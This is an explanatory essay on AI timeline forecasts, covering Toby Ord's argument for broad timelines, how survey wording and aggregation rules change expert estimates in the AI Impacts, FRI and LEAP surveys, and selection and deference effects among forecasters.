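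Ord thinks people should stop arguing about whether AI timelines are short or long and accept that they are broad. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord's main argument is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Someone who is nearly certain of 2028 to 2032 has to believe that the experts who disagree with her almost never see things more clearly than she does. Matching the definitions removes only some of that disagreement. Ord points to Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who in 2023 all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions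 were wide and overlapped a lot. In a set of published estimates from the same year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

He also worries that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction failed. He expects this to happen with 2027 because so many media outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

A wide interval such as "3 to 100 years" is very hard to prove wrong, and it lets listeners pick whichever year suits them. Ord anticipates this and compares such a listener to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts consider that possible too. The best protection is to give probabilities for particular years along with the interval, since "28% by January 2029" is much harder to dismiss than "2027 to after 2050".

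Some readers of the essay said that most people can't make sense of a probability distribution in conversation. A sentence with two dates can help, such as "it could happen before 2030 and probably will before 2040", which fits Ord's numbers. Readers also said that Ord's examples of transformative change could happen years apart. AI might double the speed of technological progress long before or long after it could take over the world, so part of his wide interval may come from a vague milestone. Ord accepted that his milestone is vague, but argued that a precise one, like the remote-jobs question, would need a second forecast of how it relates to the changes that matter.

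Ord wants governments and academics to hedge more against the early arrival of transformative AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are hedging against it too much. He gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so it has roughly a four-in-five chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives. He thinks slow projects like books, PhDs and new research fields are often worth starting.

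The objection is that people should focus on early dates even though the distribution is wide. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will be easier to plan for because it will look much like today's, and the danger will probably be greater. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while a book is of no use if AI arrives when it is only half finished.

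Suppose a slow project is worth 2 units if AI takes more than five years to arrive and nothing if it comes sooner. With Ord's probabilities, its expected value is 80% × 2 = 1.6. Suppose also that an urgent project is worth 1 unit if AI comes late and more if it comes early. To match the slow project, it needs to be worth 4 units in the early case, because 20% × 4 + 80% × 1 = 1.6. Anyone who thinks urgent work would do more good than that should choose it, even though AI is four times as likely to come late. Two people could therefore agree on Ord's entire curve and still disagree about whether to write the book, because they assign different values to urgent work.

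## How the wording of a survey question changes the answer

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and randomly assigned each of them to give either the probability of a milestone by a given year (fixed-years questions) or the year by which it would reach a given probability (fixed-probabilities questions). Two randomly assigned groups this large have nearly the same mix of optimists and skeptics, so if their answers differ by a lot, the wording is almost certainly the cause.

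### Asking for a year or for a probability

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for a probability gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts published these raw answers in its reanalysis of the survey.

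This table compares the two halves at the same dates:

| Years from 2023 | Chance of HLMI, from those who named a probability | Chance of HLMI, from those who named a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | about 77% |

The values in the last column lie on straight lines between that group's three median answers, which were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The gap grows from 13 percentage points to 27, which is large, but researchers who saw the same wording disagreed much more. Their probabilities for 20 years ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th.

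The same thing happened with individual jobs. The researchers who named probabilities gave a median 50% chance that machines could fully take over a retail salesperson's work by 2043. Of the half who named years instead, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers before comparing the halves. On those curves, the probability of HLMI reaches 50% after 17 years in one half and after 34 years in the other, so the wording again changes the answer by a factor of two. Their published median of 2047 lies between the two results because it gives both halves equal weight.

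Earlier surveys also found this effect. AI Impacts (2017) reported that fixed-years questions produced later forecasts from both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. It called the evidence "modest" and said it hadn't seen this bias elsewhere. The 2022 round showed the effect too, so it has appeared in three rounds in a row, but all of that evidence comes from one research group using nearly the same questions.

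A survey by a different team is a useful check. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others gave years for 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians look like this, again with straight lines where a group didn't answer for that year:

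| | By 2034, from probabilities | By 2034, from years | By 2100, from probabilities | By 2100, from years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | about 18% | 70% | 90% |
| Public | 30% | about 18% | 60% | over 90% |

People who name a probability sound more doubtful about 2100, the same direction as in the AI Impacts survey, but less doubtful about 2034. After fitting curves to the answers, Dreksler and colleagues tested whether the two wordings gave different median forecasts and found no significant difference (p = 0.88). If the wording had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 88% of the time.

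Even the agreement at 2100 may have arisen because respondents who had to name a year couldn't choose "never". The public's median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%. Someone who believes that can't assign a 90% probability to any year, so whatever year she names for 90% is too early. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable.

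This explanation works less well for HLMI. AI Impacts' respondents typed their answers into a box, and some wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. The two halves also already differed at 10 years, when "never" should hardly matter.

The fixed-years effect is therefore well established for AI Impacts' questions about capabilities, but it may not hold for every forecast about AI. A reader who knows only that a survey asked for probabilities can't tell whether its dates are too late, or by how much.

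### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so machines count if they could do the work, even if no employer uses them.

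The two milestones sound almost the same, but the forecasts from 2023 are far apart:

| Probability of arrival | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. FAOL should then be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But in the survey, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL has less than 20%.

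AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, with 1,714 answering the one about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL. The contradiction is therefore between two random groups from the same population, not within any one respondent's answers.

The gap appears in other rounds of the survey too. In 2022 the medians were 2060 and 2164. In the fourth round, from December 2024, they were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. The gap has shrunk from 104 years to 69 and then to 56, but the researchers still say they don't know why it is so large.

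The HLMI and FAOL answers are hard to compare partly because AI Impacts changed more than the definition between the two questions. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. A researcher who fears a world war might give a later date for FAOL simply because that question didn't exclude war.

Suppose that respondents regard HLMI and FAOL as the same event, and that a disruption always delays it past 2047. The chance by 2047 is 50% without a disruption and at most 20% with disruptions included. The chance of no disruption is then at most 20/50, or 40%, so respondents would have to expect a major disruption of science within 24 years with at least 60% probability. Few of them can be that pessimistic, so the assumption of no disruption may explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

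The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the main question, the FAOL respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. So they reached the main question with a hard case in mind, while the HLMI respondents had to think of one unprompted.

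Many respondents seem not to have considered very hard tasks when forecasting HLMI. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics within 27 years. HLMI, which is supposed to cover every task, was given a 50% chance within 24 years. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine could outdo human workers at everything without solving problems that have defeated all of them. Still, the earlier date for HLMI suggests that people more readily predict that AI will do "every task" than that it will do each task on a list of difficult ones.

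Grace and colleagues mention two further possible explanations from their own tests of the questions. One is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated don't fit this well. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If physical skill were the main obstacle, one would expect building and repair jobs near the top.

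The other possibility is that people read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in print, writing that the FAOL estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". If they made it in a report they had time to revise, some respondents probably made it while hurrying through a long survey.

The gap could mean that the researchers are inconsistent, that they think the questions are about two different events, or that they have no settled view and make one up when asked.

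In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave inconsistent answers, with lower probabilities for later years, and the analysts excluded those answers. But these people were only about 7% of respondents, and even careful respondents could have produced the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since each of them saw only one of the questions.

The idea of two different events has better support. AI Impacts found that the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 had one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI forecasts had no such split. We would expect two clusters if some respondents were forecasting what machines could do and others were forecasting how the economy would use them. But the clusters could also come from real disagreement about the last few jobs to be automated, so they are only weak evidence.

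Respondents' answers change so easily that their views may be unsettled. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, while the median for HLMI moved only 13. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was a good reason to update, but it's hard to see why it should have affected forecasts for "every occupation" (FAOL) so much more than forecasts for "every task" (HLMI). Switching the question from years to probabilities also doubled the forecast time to HLMI.

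The last two explanations probably work together. Most AI researchers have no reason to work out a date for either milestone before a survey asks for one, so they rely on whatever the question brings to mind, which for FAOL includes surgeons. A direct test would be to ask the same people both questions and show them their two answers. People who had two different events in mind would defend the gap, while people with no settled view would revise one of the dates.

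Meanwhile the public mostly sees one of the two results. AI Impacts found that the media and other writers report the HLMI figures far more often than the FAOL ones, so many people have heard of 2047 and few have heard of 2116. This is how the median answers from the 2023 survey look when the two experiments are put side by side:

| Chance of arrival within 20 years | From those who named a year | From those who named a probability |
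|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | under 10% | 2% |

Four random groups from one profession, in the same month, gave anything from 2% to 50% for what looks like nearly the same achievement.

### Percentages or odds

Wording had an even larger effect in a Forecasting Research Institute study of human extinction. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of 5% that humanity dies out by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

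FRI then ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample, giving them examples of very unlikely events and asking for the answer as "1 in X". The median for human extinction by 2100 was reportedly about 1 in 15 million, lower than the earlier 5% (1 in 20) by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues describe the effect of FRI's wording on estimates of AI risk as nearly six orders of magnitude, or a factor of almost a million.

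FRI changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. In the comments on the forum post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought that a series of very unlikely examples would have the stronger effect. Another expected odds to lower the answers even with hardly any examples, because people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events that could easily go either way, such as elections. Both ideas are plausible, but neither reader had data. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning respondents to four groups: percentages with the examples, percentages without them, odds with the examples, and odds without them.

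Extinction is a risk, while HLMI and FAOL are capability milestones, so the question format may affect their estimates differently. The format should matter most for events that people find very unlikely but can't put a number on. Some milestone forecasts are in that range, such as the 2% for FAOL within 20 years, and an odds question might well have produced a much smaller number there. It probably wouldn't have moved the 50% for HLMI by much, because a person who thinks something is as likely as not can write "50%" or "1 in 2" with equal ease.

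It is unclear whether experts would react as strongly as the public. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might exist among AI researchers to some degree, though the researchers' training with numbers might reduce it. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, which would be odd if high numbers came only from not having thought about the scale. Grace also argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would enter 0 or 1, not 5, which also counts against that explanation.

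The 2023 survey did vary the wording of its extinction questions, though it always asked for percentages. Each of these questions went to a separate random group:

| What causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
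| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The medians are close together, unlike the earlier answers, which differed by a factor of 750,000. But the last row is strange, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Researchers still gave loss of control the higher median, 10% compared with 5%, as they did in 2022.

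Portfolio reports that the median for the general question doubled to 10% in the fourth round. Someone who compared that figure with the 10% for loss of control from 2023 would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

### What might cause these effects

The experiments show that wording matters, but they are much less informative about why. Three possible explanations are anchoring, listing and rounding.

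Anchoring means that people's estimates move toward a number they have been shown. A fixed-years question shows people distant years, which may make a distant date seem normal. A fixed-probabilities question asks for the year in which the chance reaches 90%, which suggests that there is such a year. Both effects would push answers in the direction that AI Impacts found.

However, anchoring can't be the main influence on these answers. If people mostly based their answers on the years shown, HLMI and FAOL would get similar probabilities at 10 and 20 years, because both questions named those years. HLMI got 10% and 30%, while FAOL got 0% and 2%, so respondents clearly paid attention to the milestone. The survey on subjective experience also gives anchoring little support. It named 2100, a far more distant year than any in the AI Impacts survey, and the wording made no significant difference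 to the median forecasts. Anchoring is more convincing for the extinction study, where the examples were tiny numbers and the answers became tiny too, but the change of format could also explain that result.

A related explanation is that people avoid extreme probabilities and choose ones closer to the middle of the scale. Their probabilities would then be too high for early years and too low for late years, which would flatten the curve. The answers about subjective experience have this pattern, and AI Impacts also noticed slightly flatter curves in 2016. The HLMI answers from 2023 don't fit, because the researchers who named a probability gave lower probabilities than the others even at 10 years, where a preference for the middle should have raised their answers.

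Listing is about parts. When a question spells out one way in which something could happen, people can picture it, and the event may seem more likely than it did as a bare heading. The two extinction questions are good evidence for this. They differ by one phrase, random groups answered them, and naming a cause went with a higher median in both years. (Other readings are possible, since "inability to control" may also sound more alarming than "advances".)

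For FAOL, listing would work in the opposite direction. Full automation requires every occupation to be automatable, so each job a respondent thinks of is another possible source of delay. That would explain a later date, but AI Impacts always asked about single jobs first, so its surveys can't test this explanation. Giving half of the respondents the FAOL question without those questions would be a simple test, and probably more informative than repeating the same design. A list of scenarios to choose from could affect answers in a similar way.

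People's preference for round numbers is the easiest of the three to see. The median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, or 2028, 2043 and 2073. In the survey on subjective experience, the researchers' medians were 2030, 2050 and 2100, or 6, 26 and 76 years ahead. The answers are round in whichever unit people used. Someone who thinks "about 23 years" might write 20 in the first survey and 2050 in the second, which would look like a six-year change in her forecast.

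Rounding can produce differences of several years between surveys, and more for distant dates, where people jump from 50 years to 100. It can't easily turn 20 years into 40, and there is no obvious reason it would always produce later dates when people give probabilities.

### What to do with a forecast that depends on its wording

AI Impacts said in 2017 that it didn't know whether fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions gave more reliable forecasts, and Grace and colleagues said the same about the 2023 survey.

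Waiting for the outcomes won't quickly settle which wording produces more accurate forecasts. If AI advances faster than most researchers expected, the half that named years will look better on almost every milestone because its forecasts were earlier. Slow progress would likewise favor the other half, whose forecasts were later, so neither result would show which wording works better in general. A fair test needs many questions on which faster progress doesn't push all the outcomes in the same direction.

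Interpreting a survey number starts with finding the exact question, which is usually in an appendix or on the survey's website. The details to check are whether respondents named a year or a probability, whether they could answer "never", what they had to assume, and which questions came just before. A news article that says "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" leaves out all of these details.

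Measuring how far forecasts have moved between survey rounds requires comparing dates for the same milestone. In the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, the forecast for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042, and the forecast for FAOL moved from 2116 to 2098. A reader who compared the previous FAOL date, 2116, with the new HLMI date, 2042, could wrongly conclude that experts had brought their forecast forward by 74 years.

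Comparisons between surveys need the same care. LEAP's median expert named 2050 for AGI, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among respondents who named a year and 2057 among those who named a probability. LEAP's panelists named years, so 2040 is the fairer comparison. It makes the panel look more cautious than the 2023 researchers, whereas 2057 would make it look bolder. The milestones still differ, because HLMI includes physical tasks and doesn't depend on a panel's agreement.

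Changes in forecasts between surveys are safer to interpret than the forecasts themselves, provided that the questions stay the same. If a wording makes every forecast ten years too late, the error cancels when one survey's forecast is subtracted from another's. The 2023 survey allows a more direct check, because even the half of respondents whose wording produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for all respondents in 2022. Wording can't explain that shift, so the researchers expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2022.

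The difference between HLMI and FAOL shows that one of the wording effects persisted in the fourth round. Readers would need to compare the two halves in AI Impacts' own results to see whether the fixed-years effect also persisted before relying on 2042 as though it came from a single question.

Writers should report the gap between wordings as part of the uncertainty. They could say that AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance "by some year between 2040 and 2057, depending on how the survey asked", rather than "by 2047". For a fixed date, the raw answers from 2023 give HLMI a 30% to 50% chance within 20 years.

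That range covers only the two wordings that AI Impacts happened to try, so we don't know how likely it is to contain the right answer, and the FAOL question produced answers far outside it. The range is still useful for decisions. Suppose a government would start an expensive retraining program if the chance of HLMI within 20 years were above 25%. Both wordings give a chance above 25%, so the choice between them doesn't matter. If the threshold were 40%, the decision would depend on which half of the respondents the government relied on, and it would be better to look for other evidence than to pick one.

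## How many answers are combined into one forecast

The 2023 forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is an average of 1,714 researchers' answers. Another analyst combined the survey's answers differently, included those about FAOL, and got 2073. Both results require fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and then choosing a rule for combining the curves.

### From three answers to one curve

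Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues couldn't average these pairs directly, because some of the answers were probabilities and others were years. They needed a curve for each researcher, with a probability for every year.

They used the gamma distribution, a common family of curves for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and rises toward 100%. It has two parameters. The shape determines whether the probability comes mostly at the start or builds up to a later peak, and the scale stretches the curve over more or fewer years. A computer looks for the two values that make this total as small as possible:

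error = (curve at point 1 − answer 1)² + (curve at point 2 − answer 2)² + (curve at point 3 − answer 3)²

The last step is to average the curves year by year. For 2047, adding the probabilities from all 1,714 curves and dividing by 1,714 gives 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the result a "mixture" distribution. This distribution gives the same probabilities as picking one researcher at random and using her curve.

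A curve with two parameters can usually match two points, but it matches a third only by chance. For example, a hypothetical researcher might give a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. The gamma curve that matches her first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years. It gives less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the milestone takes more than 100 years, whereas she gave 1 in 10. The least-squares fit to all three answers is still very close to this curve, because an error of 10 percentage points at one point is small when squared.

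Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts in 2024 and found real cases like this. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The typical fit was acceptable, but in more than 15% of cases the curve was very far from one of the answers.

Adamczewski then tried a different measure of error, which penalizes mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and a more flexible type of curve that passes through all three points. Neither changed the aggregate much. Even if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but he ran many variations and none had a dramatic effect. Readers can therefore ignore the choice of curve in the aggregate, though not in one respondent's fitted forecast.

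### Mean, median or odds

The rule for merging the curves matters much more. Suppose three people give a 2%, 10% and 90% chance that a milestone arrives by 2035. There are three common ways to combine their answers:

- The mean is (2% + 10% + 90%) / 3 = 34%.
- The median is the middle answer, 10%.
- The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.0204, 0.111 and 9. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives 0.273. Turning that back into a probability gives 0.273 / 1.273, or about 21%.

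With n people, the last rule takes the nth root instead of the cube root. Changing one answer at a time shows how the rules differ:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 6% |
| 2%, 10%, 99% | 37% | 10% | 38% |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 0% |

The mean hardly changes when the first person's answer, the lowest, falls a hundredfold from 2% to 0.02%. This is a weakness if she has good reasons for her doubt, but it helps if she is just overconfident. When each person's probabilities for a set of outcomes add up to 100%, the means do too, which the other two rules don't guarantee.

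The geometric mean of odds does not discount extreme answers. This makes sense if the people who give them have good reason to be so confident, but a single 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, and if someone else answers 100%, the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use the rule without modifying it.

Adamczewski could use the geometric mean of odds after replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones. When he raised everything below about 10% to 10%, and lowered everything above about 90% to 90%, the result was close to the ordinary mean. In the invented case, the adjusted answers of 10%, 10% and 90% have a geometric mean of odds of 32%, and the mean of the original answers is 34%. Taking the ordinary mean is thus a little like treating anyone who is more than 90% sure, either way, as only 90% sure. Adamczewski finds that too strict,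 especially because the survey asked half of the respondents for the years at which they would be 10% and 90% sure.

A few extreme answers can't distort the median, because it doesn't depend on how far they are from the rest. But when answers split into two groups, a single changed answer can move the median a long way. If 51 people say 2% and 50 say 95%, the median is 2%. If one person then switches from 2% to 95%, the median becomes 95%, while the mean rises only from 48% to 49%. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters and come close to this situation.

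The same split helps explain why the published FAOL forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If a fifth of the respondents stay near 0%, the mean can't get much past 80%, no matter how sure everyone else is. By 2500 most of the fitted curves are close to 100%, but a minority of doubters still keeps the mean well below that. For all the milestones that Adamczewski plotted, the median starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it, so the median makes the group look more certain than the mean does.

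Years can also be combined instead of probabilities, but their mean is almost useless. Among researchers who named the year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Because "never" counts as 100 million years, fewer than 1% of researchers giving that answer would be enough to produce that mean. The median doesn't have this problem. It also gives the same curve for years as for probabilities, because a person's probability that a milestone is reached by 2060 is at least 50% exactly when their 50% year is 2060 or earlier.

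The effect also appears in older surveys where no "never" answers were turned into numbers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) covers a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents could pick any year up to 5000. For a 50% chance of human-level AI, the median year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The choice between median and mean even affects which group looks more optimistic. The median was 2040 for attendees of a conference on AGI and 2050 for a group of highly cited AI researchers, but the means were 2073 and 2072.

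*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports another survey of machine learning researchers, builds its aggregate curve from the median of each of the two fitted parameters. These two medians may come from different people, as may LEAP's median probability and median year. Differences in such rules can produce a gap of a few years between two surveys, so it helps to check the method before attributing the gap to a change of opinion.

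### One date for tasks and occupations together

Adamczewski's own version of the 2023 forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It differs from the published one in four ways, and he says how confident he is that each change is an improvement:

| Change | His confidence |
|---|---|
| Show how widely the respondents' curves range | Very high |
| Merge the HLMI and FAOL answers | Moderate |
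| Take the median instead of the mean | Very low |
| Use curves that match all three answers | High |

He has "very low" confidence in the median because he considers the mean a reasonable choice too. He picked the median mainly for convenience, since it works the same way for years and probabilities.

Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers explains most of the change in the median year from 2047 to 2073. When he analyzed the two questions separately with his preferred method, the median years were very similar to the published ones. Because more people had answered about HLMI, he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

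One reason to merge the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that the two definitions describe almost the same thing, and the difference in dates seems to come from the wording. The other is that Adamczewski expects one headline number to spread whatever the survey's organizers do, and publishing two lets people choose the one they like. He checked 20 works that cite the survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar's results. Seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six of those reported only HLMI, and one reported both. Seven is a small sample, but chance seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

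There are good reasons to keep the questions separate, though. Nobody was asked about a mixture of HLMI and FAOL, so 2073 isn't a forecast of any defined event. If respondents had two different events in mind, the merged curve describes neither. The equal weights are also arbitrary, because they depend on AI Impacts having written one question about tasks and one about occupations. With two about tasks, the merged date would have been earlier. A reader who knows the published 2047 and then sees 2073 could easily think that researchers had become more pessimistic, even though both numbers come from October 2023.

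Adamczewski answers part of this objection by pointing out that the published forecasts already merge answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, even though those answers differ a lot. Anyone who objects to merging on principle should therefore also object to 2047. But those two groups were at least asked about the same milestone under the same definition. Reporting both dates seems better when there is room. Someone who needs a single date can use 2073 if they say which answers it combines.

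His other recommendation, to show the range of opinion, is the most useful of the four. For 2048, the middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60%, a spread that the aggregate of 20% does not show. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

### Three kinds of spread

The gap between 1% and 60% shows how much people disagree. It is easy to confuse with two other kinds of spread.

A published average doesn't separate each person's uncertainty, which is the width of her own curve, from disagreement between people. Suppose everyone on one panel gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2040, while on another panel half say 0% and half say 100%. Both panels have a mean of 50%, but the members of the first agree that they are unsure, while those of the second are all certain and half of them will be wrong.

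Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the LEAP questions that let panelists express their uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

The usual way to split variation like this is:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

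Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose two forecasters predict what share of American work hours AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average individual variance is 5² = 25. Their means are each 5 points from the midpoint of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. Half of the total variance of 50 comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, about as in LEAP, so someone who looked only at the two best guesses would miss half of it.

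Readers often mistake the spread of people's medians for a probability range, because many charts show only that spread. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Each answer is only one person's median, so this range doesn't mean they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving between those years.

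The third kind of spread is sampling error, which is how much the average would change if a different random sample of researchers had answered. It shrinks as more researchers answer. If individual probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of 1,714 of them has a standard error of 35 / √1,714, or about 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends less than two points either side of the average, even though the individual answers vary widely.

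The published charts of the ESPAI forecasts show a 95% confidence band of this type. The range containing 95% of experts' answers would cover almost the entire chart, though a casual reader could mistake the band for that range. The band is also thinner for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that this comes from the larger sample and doesn't mean that researchers agreed more. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents, which by itself makes the band about half as wide.

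None of the three spreads measures how likely the experts are to be wrong as a group, because thousands of researchers could agree closely and all be twenty years off.

### Who gets asked

Sampling error also doesn't account for who was asked. The median answer of the 59 summit attendees was 2033, and 73% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035. In the December 2024 ESPAI round, the forecast for HLMI was 2042.

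Differences between the questions account for some of those nine years. The attendees were asked about automating more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, which is easier than automating every task, and they answered more than a year later. They were also asked to name a year, a format that tended to produce earlier dates in AI Impacts' surveys.

Selection probably explains the rest. A person who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to work in AI safety and is unlikely to be invited to a summit about it. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers expect AGI by 2035, and that those who do are six times as likely to go into AI safety as those who don't. The share of people in AI safety who expect AGI by 2035 would then be (30 × 6) / (30 × 6 + 70) = 180/250, or 72%, which is more than double the original 30% even though nobody changed their mind.

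This makes "AI safety leaders expect AGI by 2033" weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expect. The attendees may still be right, since people who work on a question full time may also know more about it. They also gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, while ESPAI's medians for AI causing something similar have been 5% or 10%. One critic of the survey thought the invitations favored a particular cluster of views even within AI safety, and an organizer accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

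Broad surveys also have selection problems, though usually smaller ones. ESPAI's organizers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six AI venues, and in 2023 only 15% took part. Grace says in her FAQ that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid especially attracting people worried about AI risk. Her team also checked who hadn't answered. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers overall, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others.

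That bias makes the published forecast slightly too late. If 40% of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, for example, they would make up 40% × 0.84, or about 34%, of the respondents. Correcting their share by 6 points would move a simple average of the dates by 6% × 11 years, or about eight months, which is much smaller than the effects of wording. A larger bias could come from something nobody checked, such as how busy researchers are or how fast their own areas are moving.

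For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues picked prominent people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, rather than trying to sample a whole field. The forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy differed only slightly, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. So experts' professions may matter less than whether they were chosen, or chose to take part, because of their views on AI.

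### Forecasters who have already listened to each other

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel, and less well when people have copied each other's answers.

Imagine that Anna, Ben and Cara study a milestone separately. Anna arrives at a 60% chance by 2035, and Ben and Cara at 10% each. Ben and Cara then read Anna's forecast, respect her judgment and move halfway toward it. If a journalist now asks all three, the average is much higher:

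| | Before they talk | Ben and Cara defer to Anna | All three move halfway to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Ben | 10% | 35% | 18% |
| Cara | 10% | 35% | 18% |
| Mean | 27% | 43% | 27% |

In the second column, the journalist has unknowingly given Anna's view two thirds of the weight instead of one third, because it counts fully in her own answer and half in each of the others. Famous forecasters probably get extra weight in the same way whenever their readers fill in a survey.

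If everyone moves toward the group's average instead, as in the last column, the mean stays the same but the spread halves, so the three seem to agree more closely than they did. In the Delphi method, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a way to build expert consensus, participants see anonymous feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. The method is meant to produce some convergence, so a narrow final range is weak evidence that the experts had reached the same view independently.

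Agreement among forecasters is much stronger evidence when they reached their forecasts independently. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each then says 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and say 98%. If two of the forecasters had copied the third, the right answer would still be 80%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80% in both cases, so they are too close to 50% when the evidence is separate.

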